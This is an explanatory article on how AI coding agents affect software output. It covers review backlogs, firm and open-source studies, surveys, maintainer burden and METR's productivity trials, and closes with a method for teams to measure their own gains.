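If a team can review 110 pull requests a week and agents raise the number it receives by 23 per cent, from 100 to 123, its backlog grows by 13 a week. After ten weeks, 130 pull requests are waiting, more than the team can review in a week. Colleagues may also change the same files while a pull request waits, which leaves its author with the extra work of reconciling the two versions.

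Delays start before the team reaches its limit, since pull requests arrive unevenly and some take much longer to review than others. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average time T from submission to approval, in weeks, is

T = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With a capacity of 110 and 100 arrivals, T is a tenth of a week, or half a working day. At 105 arrivals it is a day, and at 109 it is a week. Real teams don't fit this model exactly, but when their queue is nearly full, a small increase in arrivals can also double the delay.

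Capacity can also fall if reviewers send back more pull requests, because they read each of those a second time. Suppose a team can do about 124 readings a week. That was enough to review 110 pull requests when reviewers sent back 13 of every 100, but it covers only 99 if they now send back 25 of every 100. The backlog then grows by 24 a week instead of 13, and the team would fall slightly behind even if it still received only 100.

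The backlog will not keep growing at that rate forever. Developers may start fewer tasks or spend more of their week reviewing, or reviewers may skim. We cannot predict from the arithmetic which of these a company will choose.

### What happened at companies that adopted agents

The most detailed evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026). They used data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The paper's August 2026 version covers 718 firms and about 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026, including code changes, calendar entries, and issues from the issue tracker Jira.

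Chen and Stratton used difference-in-differences to compare firms that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. They argue that adoption timing is partly accidental, because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take much longer at some firms than others, for reasons that probably have little to do with how fast the firm is growing.

After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30 per cent, commits by 20 per cent and pull requests by 23 per cent. Suggestion tools had smaller effects of 12, 9 and 5 per cent, and only the increase in commits was statistically significant. These are averages over whole firms, including people who didn't use the tools, so the effect on users was probably larger.

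Chen and Stratton found no measurable rise in finished work. They counted resolved Jira issues, which firms close once the code is live, and completed "epics", which are whole features or projects. Both rose slightly, but the increases could be due to chance, and the estimates for agents rule out a gain above 12 per cent. A simple count would miss a shift to bigger issues, so they also trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The average predicted time did not change. Nor did they find a significant change in the number of employees.

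The extra code got held up in review. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the August version, reports that review time rose by 49 per cent and comments per pull request by 35 per cent. The share of pull requests with requested changes rose from 13 to 25 per cent, as in the example above. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, from the French site Developpez, also reports the 49 per cent rise and the near-doubling of requested changes.

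A revision of 14 November 2026 softens the main result. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026), a commentary by a software writer, reports that the revision covers 655 firms and runs to August 2026. After firms adopted agents, pull requests rose by 35.7 per cent and resolved issues by 13.7 per cent, though the economists call the second result borderline. In the earlier version, they had ruled out so large a gain in resolved issues. The difference could be due to improvements in agents between March and August or to changes in the set of firms. Resolved issues still grew less than half as fast as pull requests.

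Review remained slow in the newer data, where the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1 per cent. The wait for a reviewer and the review itself each lengthened by almost 60 per cent. Firms also moved people towards reviewing. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7 per cent while labour spent on review rose by 43.4 per cent.

A queue explains the longer wait, but not why reviewers write more comments and request more changes. Pull requests did not get detectably bigger in the August version, so reviewers were not simply reading more code each time. Pipeline Mag concludes that agents' drafts need more repair. Firms may also have raised their standards. One junior engineer told the researchers that the company had started requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after such code caused outages. Only one senior engineer could approve changes on that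 project, and that person looked at the junior's work about once a week.

The number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly. That suggests reviewers were catching the additional faults, as Woodruff argues, though Jira records omit unreported faults and do not measure outages. Companies that pay to analyse their engineering work may also review more carefully than most. As in any difference-in-differences study, something else may have changed at the same time as adoption.

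### From commits to software that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar pattern among individual developers. They combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's internal usage data for more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026. They compared each developer who adopted AI with an equally active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately.

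The table shows the cumulative effect of adopting all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

| Measure | Level after adoption, where 1 is no change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer says in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that developers report doing in minutes "what used to take an entire day". Yet they publish only 30 per cent more releases.

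The researchers attribute the difference to people, who still have to review the code and manage the release. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next. A low value means that more code makes up poorly for a lack of human effort. A simplified model with a single stage shows how strong this limit is. Let X be the amount of code, H the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it, and Y the finished software:

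Y = (½ X^(−3) + ½ H^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 1 / (1 + 3), or 0.25. If code (X) and human effort (H) both start at 1, Y is also 1. If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises Y to 1.21, multiplying it by 2.8 raises Y to 1.24, and even an unlimited amount of code raises Y only to 1.26. The equal weights are an assumption, and other weights would change this limit but not remove it.

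This estimate does not prove that review causes the limit, because it comes from the same pattern it is meant to explain. Agents may also write more lines for the same feature or commit more often, which would inflate the early measures without adding anything useful. Software output should not be expected to rise 17-fold even if the amount of code does. Many projects on GitHub also have only one developer, so there may be no second person whose review could delay a release.

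Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people used the new software. Since mid-2025, the number of new applications has risen sharply in the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store and more mildly on Google Play, with little change on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not increase on any of the four, and a growing share failed to reach even a modest audience. The additional applications may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The data are consistent with either explanation, and they exclude software that companies build for themselves, where faster coding may matter more.

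### What mining studies show about agents' pull requests

Many mining studies that follow individual pull requests use AIDev, a public dataset of about 456,000 pull requests from five coding agents that Li, Zhang and Hassan released in 2025. Their analysis found that projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that agents' rejected pull requests tended to be larger and often failed the project's automatic tests. Others duplicated existing work or added features that nobody wanted, and some never got a reviewer's attention.

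Acceptance rates are a poor way to rank agents. In 2025, a developer using Codex on the web could see the result before deciding whether to open a pull request, whereas GitHub Copilot's agent opened a draft pull request as soon as it started work. Codex's acceptance rate could therefore leave out failures that Copilot's would include. Many developers also merge an agent's work into their own projects with nobody else involved.

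*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reviews this research and finds that studies of the AIDev dataset contradict each other on the size of agents' changes, their acceptance, and the effort needed to review them. The results depend on which agents and repositories the researchers include and where they set their thresholds, so a single figure means little without those details.

Comparing developers with their own earlier behaviour avoids part of the problem. Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 AIDev repositories before and after they began to work with agents, along with 228 control developers in repositories without agent activity. Pull request descriptions became 76.8 per cent longer, all three measures of testing improved slightly, and coding effort stayed about the same. The agents may have written the extra text in the descriptions, which reviewers also have to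 read.

Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same thing happened among the controls, so Awan attributes the decline to wider changes in software development. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) describes rising approval and declining scrutiny of agents' code, and Awan's controls are a reason to be careful about blaming the agents. However, some of the controls may have used AI without leaving a trace, so AI could be part of the wider change.

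Awan's developers reviewed faster with or without agents, whereas Chen and Stratton found slower reviews and more comments. The studies' settings differ. Companies can require an approval and assign staff to give it, but volunteers in an open-source project can merge a change after a glance or leave it unanswered.

### Where surveys disagree on speed and stability

DORA, a research team at Google, runs a yearly survey on how organisations deliver software. Scientific American reports that 90 per cent of the nearly 5,000 respondents in 2025 used AI at work, and more than 80 per cent said it had made them more productive. DORA also asks about delivery speed, such as how often a team releases, and stability, such as how often a release causes a failure.

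In 2024, DORA associated greater use of AI with slightly slower delivery and less stability. In 2025, it associated AI with faster delivery, but still with less stability. In the talk *AI is an Amplifier*, Harvey, the head of the DORA team, explains that AI amplifies whatever an organisation already does well or badly, and names code review as one of the bottlenecks leaders have to address.

In October 2026, JetBrains, which makes programming tools, published a survey on the automatic systems that build, test and release code. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that teams using AI told JetBrains the volume of generated changes slows reviews and makes reliability hard to judge. Almost half of the organisations (48.8 per cent) use AI for some task connected with these systems, but only 8 per cent run it as a step in a build or test.

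O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* reports data from early 2026 from CircleCI, which runs automated build and test systems for other companies. Overall activity had risen by 59 per cent, but activity on the main branch, which holds the shared code, had fallen by 7 per cent for the median team. The share of builds that succeeded was 70.8 per cent, the lowest in five years. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), from CircleCI's newsletter, describes a partial recovery by August, with main-branch builds succeeding more often and teams repairing broken ones sooner. But since the first quarter, activity on separate copies of the code had risen by 40 per cent, compared with 17 per cent on the main branch, and the median was essentially unchanged since the second quarter.

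| Evidence | Speed | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| DORA survey, 2025 | Faster with more AI use | Lower with more AI use |
| JetBrains survey, October 2026 | Volume of changes slows reviews | Hard to assess |
| CircleCI build records, August 2026 | Flat for the median team, rising for the most active | Recovering from a five-year low |
| Company records in the November revision of Chen and Stratton | Slower approval, borderline rise in finished work | No significant change in bug reports |

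Sources disagree on speed partly because they count different things. A team can release more often while each pull request waits longer, if it has more of them under way. A few very active teams can also raise an average. In CircleCI's data, the top 5 per cent of main-branch workflows run 10.4 times as often as the median, up from 9.1 times a quarter earlier.

The disagreement on stability is harder to settle. A successful build can still contain faults that the tests miss. DORA's respondents described failures in live systems, which matter more, but they relied on memory and judgement. Their answers are also a year older than CircleCI's latest records, and teams may have adapted since. The evidence suggests that the average firm was delivering modestly more software by mid-2026, but it is too weak to establish whether that software fails more often.

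### The load on open-source maintainers

A company can tell its own developers to slow down, but the maintainers of an open-source project receive work from anyone. Agents have made that work easier to submit but no easier to review. Codex alone opened more than 400,000 pull requests on GitHub within two months of its release, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*.

The curl project, whose software transfers data over the internet on billions of devices, had this problem with security reports. In July 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that it was receiving about two a week. Around a fifth were worthless AI-generated text, and only about 5 per cent of that year's reports had described a real vulnerability. Three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report. At those rates, the team spent 3 to 24 person-hours a week on reports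 and learned of a real vulnerability about once every ten weeks.

At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports, to remove the incentive to send bad ones. Stenberg did not object to AI itself. In the autumn of 2025, a researcher had used AI tools, sorted their output, and sent the project a list with dozens of genuine faults, which the maintainers fixed.

Other projects restrict who may submit code. *The final bottleneck* describes how the project behind the coding agent Pi automatically closes pull requests from anyone the maintainers have not marked as trusted, and sometimes pauses all outside contributions. This works immediately, but a capable newcomer has no easy way to earn trust if the project closes their first pull request unread.

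### Ways to reduce the backlog

The table shows the effect of several remedies on the team from the start of this section in its worse situation, where it receives 123 pull requests a week, sends back a quarter of them, and falls behind by 24 a week. The sizes of the improvements are invented.

| Remedy | Weekly growth of the backlog | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Authors check their changes first, so reviewers send back 13 per cent again | 13 | Takes authors' time, and they may share the agent's misunderstanding |
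| A program approves the safest fifth without a human reviewer | About 0 | It may misjudge which changes are safe |
| Reviewers spend 24 per cent more time reading | 0 | They need to know the code |
| The team accepts at most 99 pull requests a week | 0 | 24 changes a week remain unsubmitted |
| Authors split large changes into small ones | Depends on the time each review takes | More pull requests, and nobody may see the whole |

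Review slowed down at the firms Chen and Stratton studied although pull requests had not grown, so size cannot be the main cause there. Smaller changes, the most common advice, still make a reviewer's task easier. Splitting a change helps if each piece makes sense alone, but five fragments of one payment feature can take longer to understand than the whole.

Having a second AI system review the code is already common. *Agentic Code Review* cites GitHub as saying that an agent takes part in more than one in five reviews on its platform. Pipeline Mag reports that nearly 80 per cent of the firms Chen and Stratton studied had tried an AI review tool by March 2026, but that the tools were used on only 10.8 per cent of pull requests.

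AI reviewers make many suggestions, and developers dismiss many of them, though reading each one still takes a moment. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 conversations about particular lines of code and found that agents proposed a specific edit in 56.6 per cent of theirs, compared with 20.8 per cent for human reviewers. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites earlier research in which 60 to 70 per cent of AI-generated comments remained unresolved.

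It is less clear that AI review reduces people's workload. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (November 2026), a survey, found that developers who used AI more often for review did not report less difficulty with the volume. Developers with the heaviest load have the most reason to use such tools, which could hide a benefit. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that the link between AI involvement and review delays depended on how projects had introduced AI. Reviews that an agent started, or that involved several agents, were associated with shorter delays in projects that had adopted AI gradually or moved quickly to agents. In projects that had rushed to adopt earlier language-model tools, AI involvement was associated with longer delays.

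Jellyfish found that its own developers who used an AI reviewer, Bugbot, produced about twice as many pull requests as before, with 39 per cent fewer requested changes. But their pull requests took a median of 17.8 hours to complete, compared with 5.5 hours for others, which the company puts down to more changes competing for human attention. At Assembled, a software company, the median wait for a first review grew from 3.5 hours to more than 16 after it adopted coding agents. *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026), by Assembled's technical head, describes building an automated reviewer that approves low-risk changes by itself, with promising early results. An AI reviewer shortens the human queue only if it can approve changes as well as comment on them. Mistakes do the most harm at the approval stage, so a team should first define "low-risk" narrowly, for example as changes to documentation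 or wording, and have a person check a sample afterwards.

In Kerner's survey, 47 per cent of respondents said their organisation relies on agents to review code those same agents wrote. This is the weakest form of AI review, since an agent that misread the request can misread it again. Only 14 per cent said their organisation had clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently.

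At Chen and Stratton's firms, people who already knew the code did 82.8 per cent of reviews, so hiring more engineers adds little review capacity until they have learned the system. Naming an owner for each part of the code tells authors whom to ask. But a single owner can become a bottleneck, as with the senior engineer who had time only once a week. A deputy who regularly reviews the same part gives the team a second person who understands it.

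Limits on unfinished work are the cheapest remedy to introduce. They rest on a formula known as Little's law, which holds for any steady process:

average time to finish = average number in progress / number finished per week

Confident Commit describes a team that finishes 10 changes a week. With 20 changes in progress, each takes two weeks on average. If agents let the team work on 40 at once but it still finishes 10 a week, each takes four weeks. Limiting the number in progress to 20 brings the average back to two weeks without reducing output, provided that reviewers always have changes to review. Developers who reach the limit can review a colleague's change before starting another task.

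Managers have a strong incentive to speed up review by other means. Woodruff describes a simulation from the November revision in which software output rises by 57.8 per cent by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4 per cent if it speeds up as much as coding. Woodruff warns that the time to approval also falls when reviewers stop reading. A team that sets a target for that time should also track how many approved changes it later has to repair or withdraw.

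## Measuring whether time is saved

Approval time is only part of what a change costs. To find out whether a coding assistant saves time, a developer has to add up all the work that a task takes with the tool, then compare the total with the time it would take by hand:

time with the tool = prompting + waiting + checking + (chance of failure × cost of repair)

This formula covers failures that the developer notices and fixes before finishing the task, while the earlier formula for delegation accounted for faults that nobody notices before release.

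Suppose a task takes 40 minutes by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 5 minutes on the prompt, waits 10 minutes and checks the result for 10, which makes 25. If the result is unusable, the developer throws it away and does the task by hand, so a repair costs 40 minutes. With f as the chance of failure, the tool breaks even when

25 + f × 40 = 40

The tool breaks even if the agent fails on 15/40, or 37.5 per cent, of tasks. If it fails on one task in five, the average task takes 33 minutes, 7 fewer than the 40 it takes without the tool. If it fails on half, the average is 45 minutes, 5 more than without the tool.

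A developer can easily misjudge from experience whether the tool saves time. At a failure rate of 40 per cent, it saves 15 minutes on three tasks out of five, yet the average task takes 41 minutes. Most days would include several quick successes, so the developer could remember the tool as helpful.

Repair time matters as much as the failure rate. If the agent has also changed other files and cleaning up takes an hour instead of 40 minutes, the tool breaks even at a failure rate of 25 per cent. If a second prompt always fixes the fault within 15 minutes, the tool can't lose time on this task, because even with a failure the total is at most 40 minutes, the same as working by hand.

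The calculation changes again if the developer does other work during the wait and then needs, say, 3 minutes to refocus on the agent's task. The task then takes 18 minutes of the developer's time (5 + 10 + 3), and the break-even failure rate rises to 55 per cent. The result still arrives no sooner, so the team needs to decide whether it wants to save working time or finish earlier. At 18 minutes per task, one person can supervise at most three tasks an hour, however many agents are running, and repairs take additional time.

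### Early trials of suggestion tools

The first trials gave developers short, self-contained tasks, where code is quick to check and repair. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible, with or without GitHub Copilot. Those with Copilot finished 55.8 per cent faster. A 2024 trial at Google found a gain of 21 per cent on a set task.

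Field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company then measured ordinary work. According to the summary in *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), access to the tool raised the number of completed tasks by 26 per cent across 4,867 developers, and less experienced developers gained most. However, the researchers counted pull requests as completed tasks, and a developer can produce more of them by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

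These were all suggestion tools, so the exact percentages are out of date. *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (Mohamed, Assi and Guizani, 2026) reviewed 39 peer-reviewed studies published up to December 2024. Most reported considerable benefits, such as faster development and less time spent searching for code. Their results conflicted on whether the tools improved code quality, and few studies followed developers over a long period or looked at whole teams.

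*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled the results of 14 productivity studies from 2022 to 2025 and found that the setting matters. The average gain was 0.33 standard deviations, a measure of how widely developers normally differ. If results follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen developer with the tool would outperform one without it about 59 per cent of the time.

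| Setting | Average gain, in standard deviations | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.73 | Yes |
| Company | 0.19 | No |
| Open source | 0.01 | No |

Only three of the studies took place in companies and four in open source, so they could have missed real gains in those settings. The studies also measured different things, including commits and lines of code. Maier and colleagues found no rise in the average as they added newer studies. This is weak evidence that better models don't help, because a running average changes slowly and the later studies may have set harder tests. The finding does show why a laboratory result is a poor forecast for a team with a large codebase.

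### METR's trial of early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied the opposite setting. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years and made about 1,500 commits each. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions.

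Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. This order prevented them from redefining a task to suit the tool. On the 136 tasks that allowed AI, they could use any tool or none, and most used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They could not use AI on the other 110. The developers logged their own working time, including any corrections after review, and usually recorded their screens.

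Tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. A direct comparison of average times showed a 34 per cent increase, but random assignment had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. The researchers corrected for this using the developers' advance time estimates.

| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
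| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by the developers, before each task | 24% less |
| Estimate by the developers, after the trial | 20% less |
| Measurement | 19% more |

On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed they had finished in 80 minutes with it, but they had actually needed 119. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, whether or not they could use AI. But they misjudged how much difference the tool made, which they couldn't observe because nobody does the same task twice.

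### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers' optimism may have led them to keep using a tool that was slowing them down. They knew their projects very well, so the tool had less to add. The codebases were large and complex, and much of the necessary context was not written down. The tool was also unreliable, as developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions.

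Screen recordings show that when AI was allowed, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up the tool's output and 4 per cent waiting. More time went on writing prompts and on periods when nothing happened on screen. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line the tool produced. Developers also lost time on failed attempts, and one reported having "wasted at least an hour" on a problem before solving it by hand.

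Familiarity with a task also seems to have mattered within the trial. One developer who had never used Git hooks, which run a program automatically at points such as a commit, estimated that AI had saved three hours. Developers were slowed down more on tasks where they rated themselves as experts than on unfamiliar ones. The trial was too small to establish such comparisons firmly, and the researchers describe them as suggestive.

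Critics can reasonably object that 16 people is a small sample, and that an interval starting at 2 per cent almost includes no effect. Only 44 per cent of the developers had used Cursor before, so inexperience is another common objection, but those who had used it were slowed down by a similar amount. The researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, though several hundred hours might have helped.

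Developers may have taken longer with AI because they attempted more, since their tasks with AI contained 47 per cent more lines of code for each hour of forecast work. But those who said their tasks had grown in this way were slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what would be expected if larger tasks explained the slowdown. Several developers admitted overusing AI because they were in an experiment, though the data show no clear effect of this. Some found working with AI less tiring, so people may prefer it even when it takes longer.

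The study also measured only the time of the developer doing the task, not that of reviewers. The tasks were short, averaging two hours, partly because the researchers had asked for larger ones to be split. The result is best read as good evidence about early-2025 tools used by people who already knew exactly what to do. Becker and colleagues warned against applying it to new projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

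### The second trial and the tasks it missed

METR's second trial began in August 2025 and covered 57 experienced developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. METR again allowed or forbade AI at random. METR (2026) reported the results in February.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

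Both intervals include zero, so neither group's result is firm evidence of a gain. Only ten of the original 16 developers returned, and the intervals for the two estimates overlap slightly, so the change from 19 per cent slower to 18 per cent faster is less conclusive than it looks. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before. It also thinks the trial probably understates the gain, partly because keen users of AI declined to take part.

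Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers who did join told METR that they had left out some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that take two hours each by hand. AI saves 5 per cent of the time on six of them and 50 per cent on the other four, an average of 23 per cent. If the developer leaves those four out of the trial, the measured saving is 5 per cent. If the developer leaves out only two of the four, it is about 16 per cent.

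Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if the coin flip assigned them to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the slowest tasks, the remaining ones would make working by hand look faster than it is. Time records for work with agents were unreliable too, because a developer who counts the whole wait reports a longer time than one who counts only the minutes of attention. Some developers said the finished work differed, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, so the recorded times would not always have been for equivalent work.

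METR notes that the missing developers and tasks were a minority, which limits the distortion. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent analysis, used the published data to estimate how much selection might matter. AI reduced the time by about 6 per cent over the whole sample, by 12 per cent on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and by 5 per cent on the rest. One would expect this pattern if developers can tell in advance where AI helps and hold those tasks back.

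TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the best cases in the data, which raised the estimated gain to 20 per cent. TFD deliberately favoured large gains in its analysis and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a bigger contrast. Even so, the missing cases could have had larger gains than any in the sample. A task that takes two hours instead of 20 takes 90 per cent less time, and no adjustment based on the submitted tasks can show how many such tasks were missing.

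### Trials from late 2026

METR has since tried a design that does not require anyone to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, all participants had eight hours of active working time to make the same program, which adjusts an AI model, run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

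Nobody could hold back a task in this design, because there was only one. But one task is weak evidence about the rest of a developer's work, and the target was a program's running time, which an agent can measure by itself after each attempt. The trial also had no group without AI, so it measures the improvement from one model to the other, not the total gain from AI.

*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (October 2026), a small industrial trial, shows that newer tools can still fail to save time. Robotics developers worked on six tasks with time limits. On each task, two used a coding agent and two did not. On the first day, those with the agent finished only 3 of their 12 attempts in time and were no faster on any task. On one task with a 30-minute limit, the two developers without AI finished in 14 and 26 minutes, while both with the agent ran out of time.

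In a documentation task that nobody finished in time, quality was somewhat better with the agent. Both solutions written with it partly worked, and neither of those written without it worked. A trial of four people on one day is too small to measure an average effect. Short time limits also put the agent at a disadvantage, because developers need time to explain things to it and have little chance to gain from working on something else while they wait. The trial is more useful as a reminder that specialised work can fail much more often than web development.

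### What developers report

Developers' own estimates are far higher than any measured gains. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), one participant described completing "a yearly project in 2 months from blueprint to production release". Another reported producing a 90-page document in two days, including review, instead of two weeks. Such accounts may well be accurate for the project described, but people remember their best cases, and they can only estimate how long the same work would have taken without the assistant.

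METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent estimated that AI made them three times as fast at their tasks. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

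Looking back, the same people estimated the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to what developers in METR's first trial believed, although measurements showed a slowdown. Answers of this kind can therefore agree with one another and still be mistaken, though the 2026 answers are not necessarily as wrong, since the tools are much better.

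There are other reasons to be cautious about the survey. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI were probably more willing to answer. Two questions about value should have produced nearly the same number but did not, so respondents had no precise figure in mind. METR's staff, who know about the gap in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people put the increase in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase.

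Reports of time saved can also swing sharply from year to year. Atlassian, which makes software for development teams, surveys developers annually. In *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025), 68 per cent said that AI saved them more than ten hours a week. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that this share had fallen to 26 per cent by October 2026. Between 2024 and 2025, the share who said that AI saved them any time at all rose from 38 to 99 per cent, according to Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC*.

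The tools cannot have improved that much and then lost most of their value, so something else must have changed the answers. The samples differed. Atlassian's *State of Developer Experience Report 2025* (2025) covers 3,500 developers and managers, while the 2026 survey reached just over 1,100 professionals and about 400 leaders, according to Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026). Expectations may also have changed. A developer who has used agents daily for a year no longer clearly remembers working without them, and may instead compare this month with the last.

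In 2026, 87 per cent of respondents agreed that AI helps them write and deliver code faster. But 65 per cent reported extra work reviewing AI-generated code, and about half said that meetings and searching for information slowed them down. Developers can code faster without working fewer hours if other work fills the time they save.

InfoQ reports that 28 per cent of respondents to this survey noticed clearly less friction in their work than before AI, while Inside IT reports that 72 per cent found more friction. The two figures add up to 100 per cent, so the 72 per cent probably includes people who noticed no change.

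### Speed and value

METR asked about value separately because a developer can become much faster without accomplishing much more. Speed compares the time a task takes with the time it would take without AI, while value compares what the person delivers with what they would have delivered otherwise. Speed can increase more than value when a tool makes some tasks take so little effort that people start doing them for the first time.

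METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours a week using AI to build a website, work that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. AI does not affect the other 36 hours. The academic therefore does 36 + 120 = 156 hours' worth of work in a 40-hour week, which is 3.9 times as fast as without AI. But if the academic would otherwise have spent those four hours on something equally useful, the value of the week is unchanged.

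Such tasks make up much of what developers do with agents. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts of each session. The researcher divided this estimate by the time staff had spent on those parts, which gave estimated speedups of 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person.

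The note treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain. In a sample of eight pull requests, one person would not have done about three and a half without AI, and these accounted for 47 per cent of the estimated hours. The model also tended to give longer estimates than people did, and its estimates assumed a general engineer, although staff mostly work in their specialisms. The person with the highest figure averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others. That person may have got more done or used the extra capacity for less important tasks.

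Even a real gain in coding speed affects only part of the job. By the note's calculation, someone who codes for four hours with a fourfold gain and spends four hours in meetings does 16 + 4 = 20 hours of work in eight, or 2.5 times as much. This assumes there is four times as much coding worth doing. If the team needs only as much code as before, the coding takes one hour and the meetings still take four, so the person finishes in five hours instead of eight, which is 1.6 times as fast.

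The second way of counting gives a general formula. If coding made up a share s of the work before and the tool makes it k times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

times as fast. *Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice* (2026), a company's evaluation of Claude Code, puts work related to code at 30 to 40 per cent of the time on a software project. With s at 35 per cent, a threefold gain in coding makes a project 1.3 times as fast, and instant coding would make it only 1.54 times as fast. A tool that also helps with design, documents or planning acts on a larger share and can do better.

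METR expected speed to increase more than value in most cases, and respondents' answers fit that. A developer's claim to work "three times as fast" could therefore be accurate even if the employer benefits much less. The company records described earlier also show much larger increases in code than in finished work. Value can occasionally grow more than speed. For example, an agent may make possible an important project that nobody on the team had the skill to attempt, in which case nobody can sensibly estimate how long it would have taken by hand.

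### How a team can measure its own gain

A team can copy the main features of METR's first trial at little cost. Suppose six developers finish about 30 tasks a week.

1. Write down each task, what would count as finishing it, and how long it should take by hand.
2. Flip a coin to decide whether the developer may use the assistant.
3. Record minutes of attention and the date of completion separately, and leave out time spent on other work while an agent runs.
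4. Add the reviewer's time, and any time spent on repairs over the following month.
5. Keep every task in the group the coin gave it, including those that went badly and those where the developer chose not to use the tool.

Dividing each task's actual time by its estimate allows a fair comparison between the groups. If three tasks with AI give ratios of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.6, and three without give 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2, the cube root of each set's product gives typical values of 0.86 and 1.03. Tasks with AI therefore took about 16 per cent less time. An ordinary average would give more weight to a single large overrun, such as the 1.6.

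Six tasks are too few to prove anything. The width of the confidence interval in METR's first trial indicates roughly how many tasks a team would need. The table assumes that the team's tasks vary as much as METR's did, that the coin splits them equally, and that the trial finds no difference.

| Tasks | 95% interval around a result of no change | Duration at 30 tasks a week |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32% less time to 47% more | Less than 2 weeks |
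| 200 | 16% less to 19% more | 7 weeks |
| 800 | 8% less to 9% more | 27 weeks |

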